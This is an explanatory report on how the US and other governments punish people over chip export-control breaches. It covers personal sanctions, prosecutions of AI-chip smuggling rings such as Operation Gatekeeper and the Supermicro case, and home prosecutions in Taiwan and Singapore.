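The US acted far more severely against the company than against its executives. Arresting Shi would have removed one man who no longer ran ZTE, and might have produced a witness after years of hearings. The denial order halted a manufacturer with about 75,000 employees within weeks. In less than three months, the US had obtained $1 billion from ZTE, a change of leadership and inspectors inside the company.

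The ban was a crude way to punish the guilty, though. The four people who signed the proposal should already have left under the 2017 plea, which means that many of those who lost their jobs in 2018 had not signed it. Factory workers and American suppliers suffered too. The harm was so great that it became a subject of trade talks, and the US gave up the ban in exchange for money and supervision. An arrest is easier to sustain because it hurts fewer people, although Meng's arrest also ended in a bargain.

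The order was powerful only because ZTE could not function without American parts. Smugglers do not have that dependence, and large Chinese companies have worked to reduce theirs. A government that wants to pressure a particular person therefore needs measures that apply to the person rather than the company.

### Five measures against a named person

| Measure | Imposed by | What the target loses | Way out |
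|---|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Treasury | Property in the US or in American hands, and often any international bank account | Petition the Treasury or sue in a US court |
| Entity List entry | BIS, after a vote by several departments | American goods, software and technology | Written request, which needs a unanimous vote |
| Denial order | BIS | Any part in business that involves items subject to the EAR | Appeal within Commerce, or wait until it expires |
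| Visa ban | State Department | Entry to the US, sometimes for close family too | Ask for a waiver or for the ban to be lifted |
| Reward offer | State Department | Safe travel, and the ability to trust associates | None, unless officials withdraw it |

An asset freeze blocks everything the sanctioned person owns under American jurisdiction, as well as companies at least half owned by blocked people. The person keeps legal title but cannot sell or spend the assets without a Treasury licence. Foreign banks can also be wary of dealing with sanctioned people, even senior officials. In August 2020 the US sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, over the city's national security law. Three months later, she said she kept piles of cash at home. The Hong Kong government rejected the sanctions, but it was paying her salary in cash because she had no bank account.

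Shi's Entity List entry did much less. Suppliers need a licence for any item subject to the EAR if he is the buyer, an intermediate recipient or the final user, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications. He can still use a bank, own a house abroad or board a plane. For a retired executive, the direct loss may be little more than access to American computers and software. The entry would matter more if he ran another technology company, because suppliers would have to work out whether he was a party to their deals.

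BIS can impose a denial order on an individual and often does so after an export conviction, for up to ten years from the conviction. The order bars negotiating, financing and transporting as well as buying, so it can end the career of a freight agent or electronics broker.

Visa bans need the least evidence. The secretary of state can exclude a foreigner whose entry could have serious consequences for American foreign policy, and officials need not publish the name. In July 2020 the State Department announced such restrictions on some employees of Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, which it accused of helping governments abuse human rights. How much a visa ban hurts depends on the person's ties to the US.

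The State Department offers rewards, often of millions of dollars, for information that leads to an arrest or conviction. This gives any driver, accountant or rival who knows of a wanted person's planned trip a reason to report it. Rewards work best alongside an indictment, since police still need a legal ground to detain the person.

### How the measures combined against Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a metals trader from Dalian in north-east China. American officials have long accused him of supplying materials for Iran's missiles. The Treasury froze the assets of his main company in 2006 and his own in 2009. Prosecutors in Manhattan alleged that he kept trading through front companies, which made about 165 transactions in US dollars, worth more than $8.5 million in total. In April 2014 several American departments acted against him on the same day.

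The US first targeted his banking, seizing almost $6.9 million that it linked to his front companies, without touching an account in China. A Chinese bank that holds dollars for a customer usually keeps its own dollars at a bank in New York, and American law allows the government to seize an equivalent sum there. The Chinese bank then has to recover the money from its customer. A bank that has been through this has good reason to check who owns its clients' companies.

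Li also lost suppliers. The asset freeze already barred Americans from selling to him, and BIS now put nine of his Chinese suppliers on the Entity List for dealing with him, so they risked losing access to American goods. To restrict his travel, prosecutors unsealed an indictment and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He could no longer safely visit any country that might extradite him.

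He could still live and trade in China, where he has remained beyond the reach of American courts. The measures made his business more expensive and confined him to places where the US could not have him arrested, but they could not force him to stop. It is harder to establish whether they deter others, and China has responded by sanctioning Americans by name.

### The "US persons" rule

The October 2022 controls on China's chip industry restricted a class of people without listing any of them. The "US persons" rule covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, refugees under US protection, American companies, and anyone in the US. They need a licence to support the production in China of certain advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Support includes delivering or servicing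 equipment and authorising others to do so, but BIS later explained that clerical work does not count.

Under the rule, American engineers at Chinese chip companies had to change jobs, obtain a licence that BIS would probably refuse, give up their American status or risk prison. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The press reported that month that Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

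An arrest could hardly have achieved this so quickly. These people had families, property or pensions in the US and expected to go back, so they took the threat seriously without seeing anyone extradited. In October 2023, BIS narrowed the rule to exempt Americans who work for companies based in the US or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners control them. Most of the burden now falls on Americans employed by Chinese companies. Many of those engineers were born in China, and the rule may have pushed some of them to settle in China for good.

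### A law aimed at trade-secret theft

In January 2023 President Biden signed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The theft must threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The president must report the offenders to Congress every year and impose sanctions on them, unless he decides that a waiver is in the national interest. Individuals face an asset freeze and a visa ban.

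The law also covers chief executives and board members of offending companies because of the positions they hold. The ZTE case concerned exports, not theft, but under a similar rule a ZTE director who had never seen the 2011 proposal could have lost his bank accounts because of what others had signed. In February 2026 the government used the law against Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whom it accused of buying hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor.

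### Punishment without a trial

Critics object that personal sanctions can ruin someone who has never had a chance to answer the accusation. Officials could list Shi with only "reasonable cause to believe" that he had acted against American security or foreign policy interests, whereas prosecutors would have had to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt to convict him. BIS gave him no warning and published two of his addresses. The committee that runs the list, which includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, can add a name by simple majority but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep someone on it indefinitely.

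BIS defended the lack of warning in the same notice, arguing that a person who knew of a coming listing could rush purchases, set up aliases or change addresses. Officials also describe the Entity List as a way to prevent future harm, not a punishment, and point out that foreigners have no right to buy American goods. Anyone on the list can apply for removal. BIS says it cannot publish all its evidence because some of it is classified.

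This reply is fairly convincing for Shi, who lost only access to American goods and had signed a document that anyone can read. It is weaker for asset freezes, which take away money that people already have and may last for years, sometimes on evidence that the target never sees. The need for secrecy justifies acting without warning, but it does not explain why a full hearing cannot follow soon afterwards.

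The available remedies depend on the sanction. Someone whose assets the Treasury has frozen can ask it to reconsider, by disputing the facts or showing that their conduct has changed, and can then sue, but judges usually defer to the government. The Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska sued and lost on appeal in 2022. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so a person on the Entity List depends largely on the committee that put them there. Courts rarely examine visa refusals.

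European courts look more closely at the evidence. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the EU's 2022 sanctions on the Russian bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman because the EU had not substantiated its reasons. Both men remained under sanctions because of later decisions, so even a successful challenge may not unfreeze someone's money.

Companies also have more to offer than individuals in return for relief from sanctions. ZTE left the Entity List by paying a fine and accepting monitors, and it later paid another $1 billion to have the denial order lifted. Someone in Shi's position can offer information or a promise to behave, but giving American investigators information about a former employer could be dangerous for someone living in China.

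## Who has been arrested for smuggling AI chips, and who stayed out of reach?

The US could punish ZTE's managers by threatening the company, but most chip smugglers have no company worth threatening, so American prosecutors pursue the smugglers themselves. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the Justice Department announced six large cases against 16 people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China or trying to. The authorities have caught 15 of them, apparently all in the US and without any extraditions. The sixteenth, a Taiwanese citizen named Ruei-Tsang Chang, remains a fugitive.

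| Case | Goods alleged | Route to China | Main charges | Place of arrest | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Malaysia | Illegal export | California | Two people charged |
| Hon Ning Ho and others, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering | Florida, Alabama, California | Four people charged |
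| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, exported or attempted | Singapore and Hong Kong, later Canada | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling | New York and Virginia; Alan Hsu lives in Texas | Hsu pleaded guilty; two others deny the charges |
| Stanley Zheng and others, March 2026 | 750 servers ordered for $170 million, never delivered | Thailand (planned) | Conspiracy to smuggle and to break export controls | Two surrendered; Zheng in custody | Three people charged |
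| Supermicro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought by an intermediary | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the US | California | Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty; Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling | California | Charged |

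The dollar figures measure different things. Zheng's group allegedly ordered $170 million of servers and received none. Hsu's $160 million includes chips he tried and failed to export. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is what the intermediary bought over two years. The only figure prosecutors have given for servers that reached China is about $510 million, which covers a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

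### Small companies and invented customers

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28-year-old Chinese nationals, lived near Los Angeles and did business as ALX Solutions. The charges cover October 2022, when the chip controls began, to July 2025, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. PC Gamer reported that prosecutors allege the company sent at least 20 shipments meant for China before December 2024 and falsely labelled one containing chips that needed a licence. Agents searched the office and seized both defendants' phones, which the Justice Department said held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade American law. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond.

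In the Florida scheme, Ho and Cham Li owned the sham property company in Tampa that bought the chips, and Brian Raymond allegedly supplied some of them through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was a 45-year-old Chinese national on a student visa. According to the Justice Department, the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Agents stopped the group's last two shipments, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200s, and the government now wants to keep the H200s.

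Zheng, a Chinese national, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, seem not to have smuggled any chips. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The Justice Department said he signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there. A company's compliance checks blocked the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed, Gerut reported. Prosecutors could still charge all three because conspiracy is a crime even if no goods are shipped.

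Much of the evidence comes from the group's own messages. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch for new partners who could find Chinese buyers or pose as customers. In an exchange now in the court file, Zheng told him to delete every reference to China and added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the allegations are true, the supplier's compliance staff stopped these chips more than two years before anyone was arrested.

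In the newest case, agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 in southern California, where he had used a company called Earthmade Computer to buy and export servers in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he used false paperwork and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the buyer.

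The Justice Department's announcement, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), describes the chips as commonly used for "Super Intelligence (SI)". A year earlier, the department called the same kind of chip AI technology. US documents from late 2026 often use the new term simply to mean AI, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean machines more capable than any human.

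### Inside Operation Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper is the best documented of the smaller cases because investigators watched part of it happen. Hsu owned Hao Global, a shell company in Houston. According to The Wire China, he agreed to buy about 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In October 2024 he paid $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that can each hold eight H100s. He told Lenovo that the final user was in the US, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

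Hsu's next order was larger, at 300 boards costing $55.6 million. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, sent him $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit. This time he said the customer was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents intercepted the first shipment in Atlanta in February.

Hsu then began using warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of the invented brand. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer, organised the workers through a group chat. One worker told investigators that the pay was in cash, according to CyberScoop. The boxes left for Canada as "adapters", and investigators think they probably went on to China.

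In early May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent to talk to the workers, then removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return but wanted to inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly assembled the inspectors, at least four of them from his staff. On 27 May they opened the boxes in a warehouse that BIS controlled, while agents watched on cameras. The money went into a government account. The next day three lorries came for the chips, and agents detained the goods.

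Agents arrested Hsu that month. Covering Katy News reported that he pleaded guilty in October and agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor in Houston, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025). Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston.

American agents have no police powers abroad, so they could hardly have run this operation in Malaysia. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this scheme ran through the US, "where law enforcement is much more active".

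### The day the H200 became a legal export

The Justice Department announced Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. In the announcement, Ganjei called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that whoever controlled AI technology would control the future. Hours later, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. H200s made up 1,600 of the 2,400 chips in Hsu's $55.6 million order.

Democrats and China hardliners attacked Trump's decision, and the argument overshadowed the arrests. The timing also lets defence lawyers ask how a shipment of H200s could have endangered the US in May if the president was content to sell them in December.

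This argument is a weak defence to the charge. Exporters still needed a licence after Trump's decision, and the defendants had none. Even if BIS had abolished the requirement, the defendants could still have been tried for breaking it while it was in force. In *United States v. Hark* (1944) the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of meat dealers under a wartime price rule that the government had since revoked. Selling chips to customers officials have approved is also different from sending them to a buyer whose name is hidden from officials.

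Trump's decision to allow sales of some chips may matter more at sentencing, when federal guidelines let judges consider how far an export offence threatened American security. It would not help every defendant, since the Supermicro indictment also names the B200, a newer and more powerful chip that the decision did not cover.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors referred to it in the indictment only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but the press identified it immediately. One of the alleged smugglers, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company. He was a 71-year-old US citizen who sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. The third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker from Taiwan whom prosecutors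 call a "fixer".

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the US and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Liaw, Chang and the company's executives allegedly prepared false documents so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

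The scheme was vulnerable to inspection because Supermicro's compliance staff and the US government could ask to see the servers. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers that had already gone to China, in time for a Supermicro audit in August 2025.

Some of the dummies were later used to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved these onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and prosecutors have published the pictures.

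The allegations show why certificates and inspections are poor safeguards when a seller's own managers are involved. A reseller's false certificate normally has to get past the manufacturer's sales staff, who may notice that a small company is ordering too much. In this case, the sales managers allegedly made up the false account themselves. The inspections failed because they relied on serial number stickers, which can be put on a different machine.

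Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in March 2026 on the day the court unsealed the indictment, and both appeared in court in northern California. Liaw pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the US and obstructing justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The original indictment included only the first three. Sun made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

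If Sun's plea deal includes testimony, prosecutors will have a witness who handled the dummy servers and can say who wanted them there. His testimony would matter because the videos incriminate him but not Liaw. A jury would still have to decide whether Liaw knew where the servers were going. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 when the defence revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro.

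Supermicro is not a defendant, and according to the indictment, the smugglers deceived its compliance staff. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators. Liaw has left the board. Gerut reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had sent the company two subpoenas, the second in April 2026.

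### Where the arrests took place

Six of the 15 arrests were in California, two in Florida, and one each in Alabama, New York and Virginia. Kelly and English surrendered. The other two were Hsu, whom prosecutors charged in the part of Texas where he lives, and Zheng. Gerut does not say where agents arrested Zheng, but neither case appears to have involved extradition.

Some of these people did not live permanently in the US. Yuan is a Canadian citizen who lives in Mississauga, Ontario, and agents arrested him near his company's office in Virginia. If he had been at home, the US would have needed to extradite him from Canada, as it tried to do with Meng Wanzhou. Sun and Chang are both citizens of Taiwan and faced the same three charges. Agents found Sun in California, and he had pleaded guilty seven months later. If Chang is in Taiwan, the US cannot extradite him.

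Extradition has played almost no part in the American chip cases so far, unlike in the cases over electronics for Russia. No transit country on the chip routes has publicly handed over a suspect to the US, although Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore have extradition treaties with it. Singapore and Taiwan have prosecuted suspects themselves. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

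The pattern also reflects which schemes American agents can detect. All six involved someone in the US who bought, sold or arranged the goods, and who left emails, bank records and boxes there. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who buys servers from a local distributor and sells them in Shenzhen may leave no such evidence in the US. If such traders do much of the smuggling, the American cases provide little information about them.

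Some foreign cases may still be under seal, and at the pace of the Russian extraditions, a broker arrested in Asia in mid-2026 might not reach an American court until 2027. Prosecutors may also have decided that foreign courts would be unreceptive to extradition requests. They have charged these defendants mostly with export offences and smuggling, which suit a trial in the United States. The only charge against Chang that rests on deception is conspiracy to defraud the United States, which carries at most five years in prison, compared with 20 for the export conspiracy. A foreign judge would still have to find an equivalent offence in local law.

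Arresting people at home also causes less trouble abroad. The Gatekeeper arrests did not force any third country to choose between the US and China. After them, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing requires its citizens overseas to obey local laws and protects their legitimate rights, Axios reported.

### Sellers and brokers, but no buyers

Three of the 16 defendants worked on the supply side: Liaw and Chang at Supermicro, and Raymond in Alabama. Eleven allegedly worked between the supplier and the buyer, mostly by running front companies, placing orders or finding customers. The other two are Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling, and Yuan, who allegedly helped recover the chips.

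Nobody has been charged as the final customer in China. Yuan comes closest, because his parent company supplies data centres to firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but prosecutors accuse him of helping a Hong Kong logistics company, not of buying chips for his own. The Justice Department says he and Gong each conspired with employees of the logistics company and of a Chinese AI company, none of whom is among the defendants.

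Fortune Global, which paid Hsu's deposit, has not been publicly charged either. The Wire China found signs that a larger logistics company in Shenzhen controls it, including a website registered with that company's email address. Prosecutors also have not publicly charged the broker filmed beside Sun or the executives of the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case. The broker and executives may be cooperating, or a court may have sealed charges against them.

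American law would allow prosecutors to charge the buyers as conspirators, but China would not extradite them, so an indictment would mainly restrict their foreign travel. It would also reveal what investigators know about the network, and keeping that secret may be more useful to them than a warrant that nobody will execute.

Buyers do lose money when a scheme fails. In Gatekeeper, the US seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and the ransom went to the agents who had taken the chips. A Chinese company that has paid in advance through intermediaries in several countries is unlikely to get a refund. But it can spread its orders among many brokers and treat occasional seizures as a cost of doing business.

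Brokers are plentiful. The Wire China found that two of the pallets that reached the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the publication that many of the people involved are opportunists who may own a legitimate trading company and then discover how much more they can earn by reselling chips.

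Insiders at a large manufacturer are scarcer, because few people can approve billions of dollars of orders for servers that other customers are waiting for. Those who can usually have careers, shares and homes to lose. Liaw lived in Fremont, a short drive from Supermicro's headquarters, so agents did not have to wait for him to travel. The threat of arrest is probably most effective against people like him, especially when they work in the US.

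Chang had a similar job but worked in Taiwan. In a separate Justice Department release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Manhattan prosecutors thanked the Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to foreign governments, but did not say what it had done. If the office has asked other countries to look for Chang, he could be brought before an extradition judge if he travels to Japan or Singapore. He would be the first person in these cases to appear before one.

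## When do other governments prosecute at home instead?

In August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, over Nvidia servers that had gone to China. Taiwanese law forbids extraditing citizens to the US, so unless the suspects left Taiwan, only a Taiwanese court could try them. Singapore has an extradition treaty with the US, but it too has charged chip brokers in its own courts.

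A government that prosecutes at home applies its own law and decides whom to charge and when to stop. It also avoids handing a Chinese citizen to the United States, China's main rival. But its prosecutors must find a local offence that fits and prove it, often with evidence held in other countries.

### Taiwan's case against company insiders

Nvidia and Super Micro restrict sales of servers containing the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Buyers must be on Nvidia's approved list, must document who will use the servers and may not resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site.

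Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) sets out how, according to prosecutors, a server dealer called Flying Tiger Technology got past these checks. It obtained a place on the approved list and ordered 130 servers, supposedly to run in space rented from the data-centre company Chief Telecom. Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew this, and that the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, told his employer that the verification was complete. (He is not the Ruei-Tsang Chang whom the US wants in the Supermicro case.)

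The buyers received 74 of the servers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly to China, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities in their paperwork, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The head of Flying Tiger, who allegedly received more than $21.2 million, is still at large.

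Breaking US chip controls is not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), so prosecutors used other laws. They charged eight of the nine defendants with forgery, over false end-user documents, and with breach of trust, the offence of betraying interests one is supposed to look after. The ninth allegedly issued false invoices that helped drain about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor whose chief executive is also on trial.

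Breach of trust suits this case because the companies' own staff allegedly deceived them. The charge would be much harder to use if a company's leaders had approved the sales, because the staff would not have betrayed the company. American prosecutors do not have this problem, since an unlicensed export violates ECRA whether or not the seller was deceived.

The case went from the first detentions to indictments in about three months. A Keelung court ordered the first three suspects detained on 21 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Prosecutors detained the Nvidia manager on 28 July, according to Stanciuc's *Taiwan detains an Nvidia employee as its chip-smuggling probe reaches the chipmaker* (2026). They indicted all nine suspects on 24 August. It is the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling,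 according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

Prosecutors want up to five years in prison for seven defendants, and leniency for two who confessed. No verdict had become public by mid-November, when SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) relayed foreign press reports that Nvidia had privately sought help from Taiwanese officials. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it.

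### Singapore's charge of fraud on the supplier

Singapore's police raided a group of server traders on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day: Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming, a Chinese national. The servers had come from Dell and Super Micro and gone on to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said they might contain Nvidia chips and might have travelled further, but that his officers could not trace them beyond Singapore's borders.

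Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it expects companies there to take them into account. "We can only enforce our domestic laws," Shanmugam told reporters, according to the ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). But Singapore does punish people who lie to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done.

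The alleged lie was about who would use the servers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and a colleague, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that the Aperia group, one of their own companies, would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as an ECRA count.

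Shanmugam called the case unrelated to the speculation about American export controls. The charge does not depend on those controls, but the facts are connected to them. Suppliers ask who the end user is largely because US rules make the answer matter, and Singapore's courts will judge whether the answer was false. In Meng Wanzhou's case, Justice Holmes likewise treated American sanctions as the background that explained why a lie mattered. The defendants may argue, as smugglers elsewhere could, that the suppliers were paid.

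The case has grown since the first charges. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026, then added money-laundering charges and charged four companies in July. Police blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million), which Wei allegedly bought partly with the proceeds. On 13 November, Shi Bingzhe became the fifth person charged. He faces 41 charges, and his companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the total charged at five people and six companies.

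The courts have been much slower. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, 16 months after the first charges, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

Part of the difficulty is getting evidence. The police asked the US for records on Supermicro's sales, complained in July 2025 that the company's cooperation was limited, and have repeated the request several times since September 2025. The ministry says the police have received little. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own Supermicro case, which became public only in March 2026. Unlike an extraditing state, a state that holds the trial itself has to prove guilt, and it may depend for evidence on foreign agencies that have other priorities.

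### Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia's trade ministry said in March 2025 that it was investigating the servers sent from Singapore, The Edge Malaysia reported. Public charges over the servers are hard to find. Malaysia has long said that it recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council, so its prosecutors have little reason to enforce an American rule.

In July 2025, however, the ministry began to require a Malaysian permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping powerful American AI chips. A broker who sends such chips to Shenzhen without a permit now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysia can therefore prosecute the broker at home, and a Malaysian judge who receives an extradition request can compare the American offence with a local one.

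Thailand has a weaker basis for either. Its main export control law, passed in 2019, targets goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, a category that fits data-centre servers poorly. Several of the American cases involve Thailand as a transit point or false destination, and The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* reports that the Supermicro network also routed servers through a government entity there. If that is right, Thai investigators would have to start by investigating their own government. Thai prosecutions of chip brokers are as hard to find as Malaysian ones.

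### When the technology is their own

Governments prosecute people who steal from domestic companies without American encouragement. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets of the 2-nanometre process, the most advanced that the chipmaker TSMC was then preparing. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Prosecutors used the National Security Act, which has special penalties for stealing technology that Taiwan considers vital, and sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years.

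South Korean courts have imposed long sentences too. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison, before any appeal, for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people in a case involving a later generation of Samsung's memory chips.

The Netherlands has used a domestic prosecution both to protect its industry and to enforce sanctions. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. Dutch prosecutors did not need a fraud charge because EU rules prohibited what he had done.

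Theft of trade secrets does not always lead to prison. In November 2025 the Taichung District Court in Taiwan accepted a plea deal from a man who had copied trade secrets for use abroad. It sentenced him to 18 months in prison, suspended for three years on condition that he pay compensation.

Taiwanese prosecutors asked for 14 years in prison for the leading defendant in the TSMC case and five for the Nvidia manager. Taiwan's law treats the loss of TSMC's process as harm to the nation, but treats the sale of 74 American-designed servers to China mainly as harm to the companies that sold them.

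### Speed, sentences and friction

| Case | Time taken | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Keelung servers, tried in Taiwan | 3 months from first detentions to indictment | Up to 5 years sought |
| Aperia servers, tried in Singapore | 1 day from raids to first charges; no pleas 16 months later | Up to 20 years per fraud charge |
| Samsung memory chips, tried in South Korea | About 13 months from charge to verdict | 7 years at first instance |
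| Former ASML engineer, tried in the Netherlands | About 11 months from arrest to sentence | 3 years |
| Alexander Suvorov, extradited by Sweden | 9 to 10 months from arrest to surrender | Up to 20 years per ECRA count |
| Andrey Shevlyakov, extradited by Estonia | 29 months to surrender, about 40 to his guilty plea | Up to 40 years |
| Meng Wanzhou, arrested in Canada | Almost 34 months, never surrendered | None; charges dropped |

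Extradition can take as long as an entire trial at home. The Rotterdam court sentenced the engineer in roughly the time that Sweden and Italy took just to hand over their suspects. But the Dutch case was relatively simple, with one defendant and evidence close at hand, and home cases can also be slow, as in Singapore.

The American sentences look heavier mostly because the table compares American maximum terms with sentences actually imposed elsewhere. Shevlyakov will probably get far less than 40 years. The seven-year sentence in Seoul is much longer than the time Arthur Petrov spent in custody before the US traded him. A home state also has less reason to trade its prisoner, because the other side is usually not holding any of the home state's citizens.

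Home prosecution has also caused less trouble with Beijing. China detained two Canadians after Meng's arrest, but no similar step is known to have followed the Keelung or Singapore charges, even though the Singapore defendants include a Chinese national. It is harder for Beijing to object when a country applies its own fraud law to lies told there.

Singapore's dispute has been with Washington instead. The ministry published its complaint about American help on 12 November 2026. Over the next day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, and both sides promised to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). The State Department told Garekar it had nothing to add, and the FBI did not reply.

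### Do partners act only under pressure?

Supporters of home trials can argue that they avoid several risks of extradition. Nobody has to show double criminality, persuade a minister to sign an order or worry about what an American president might say. The charges also stand if American policy changes. If Washington licensed every B300 bound for China, the defendants in Keelung would still be accused of forging documents.

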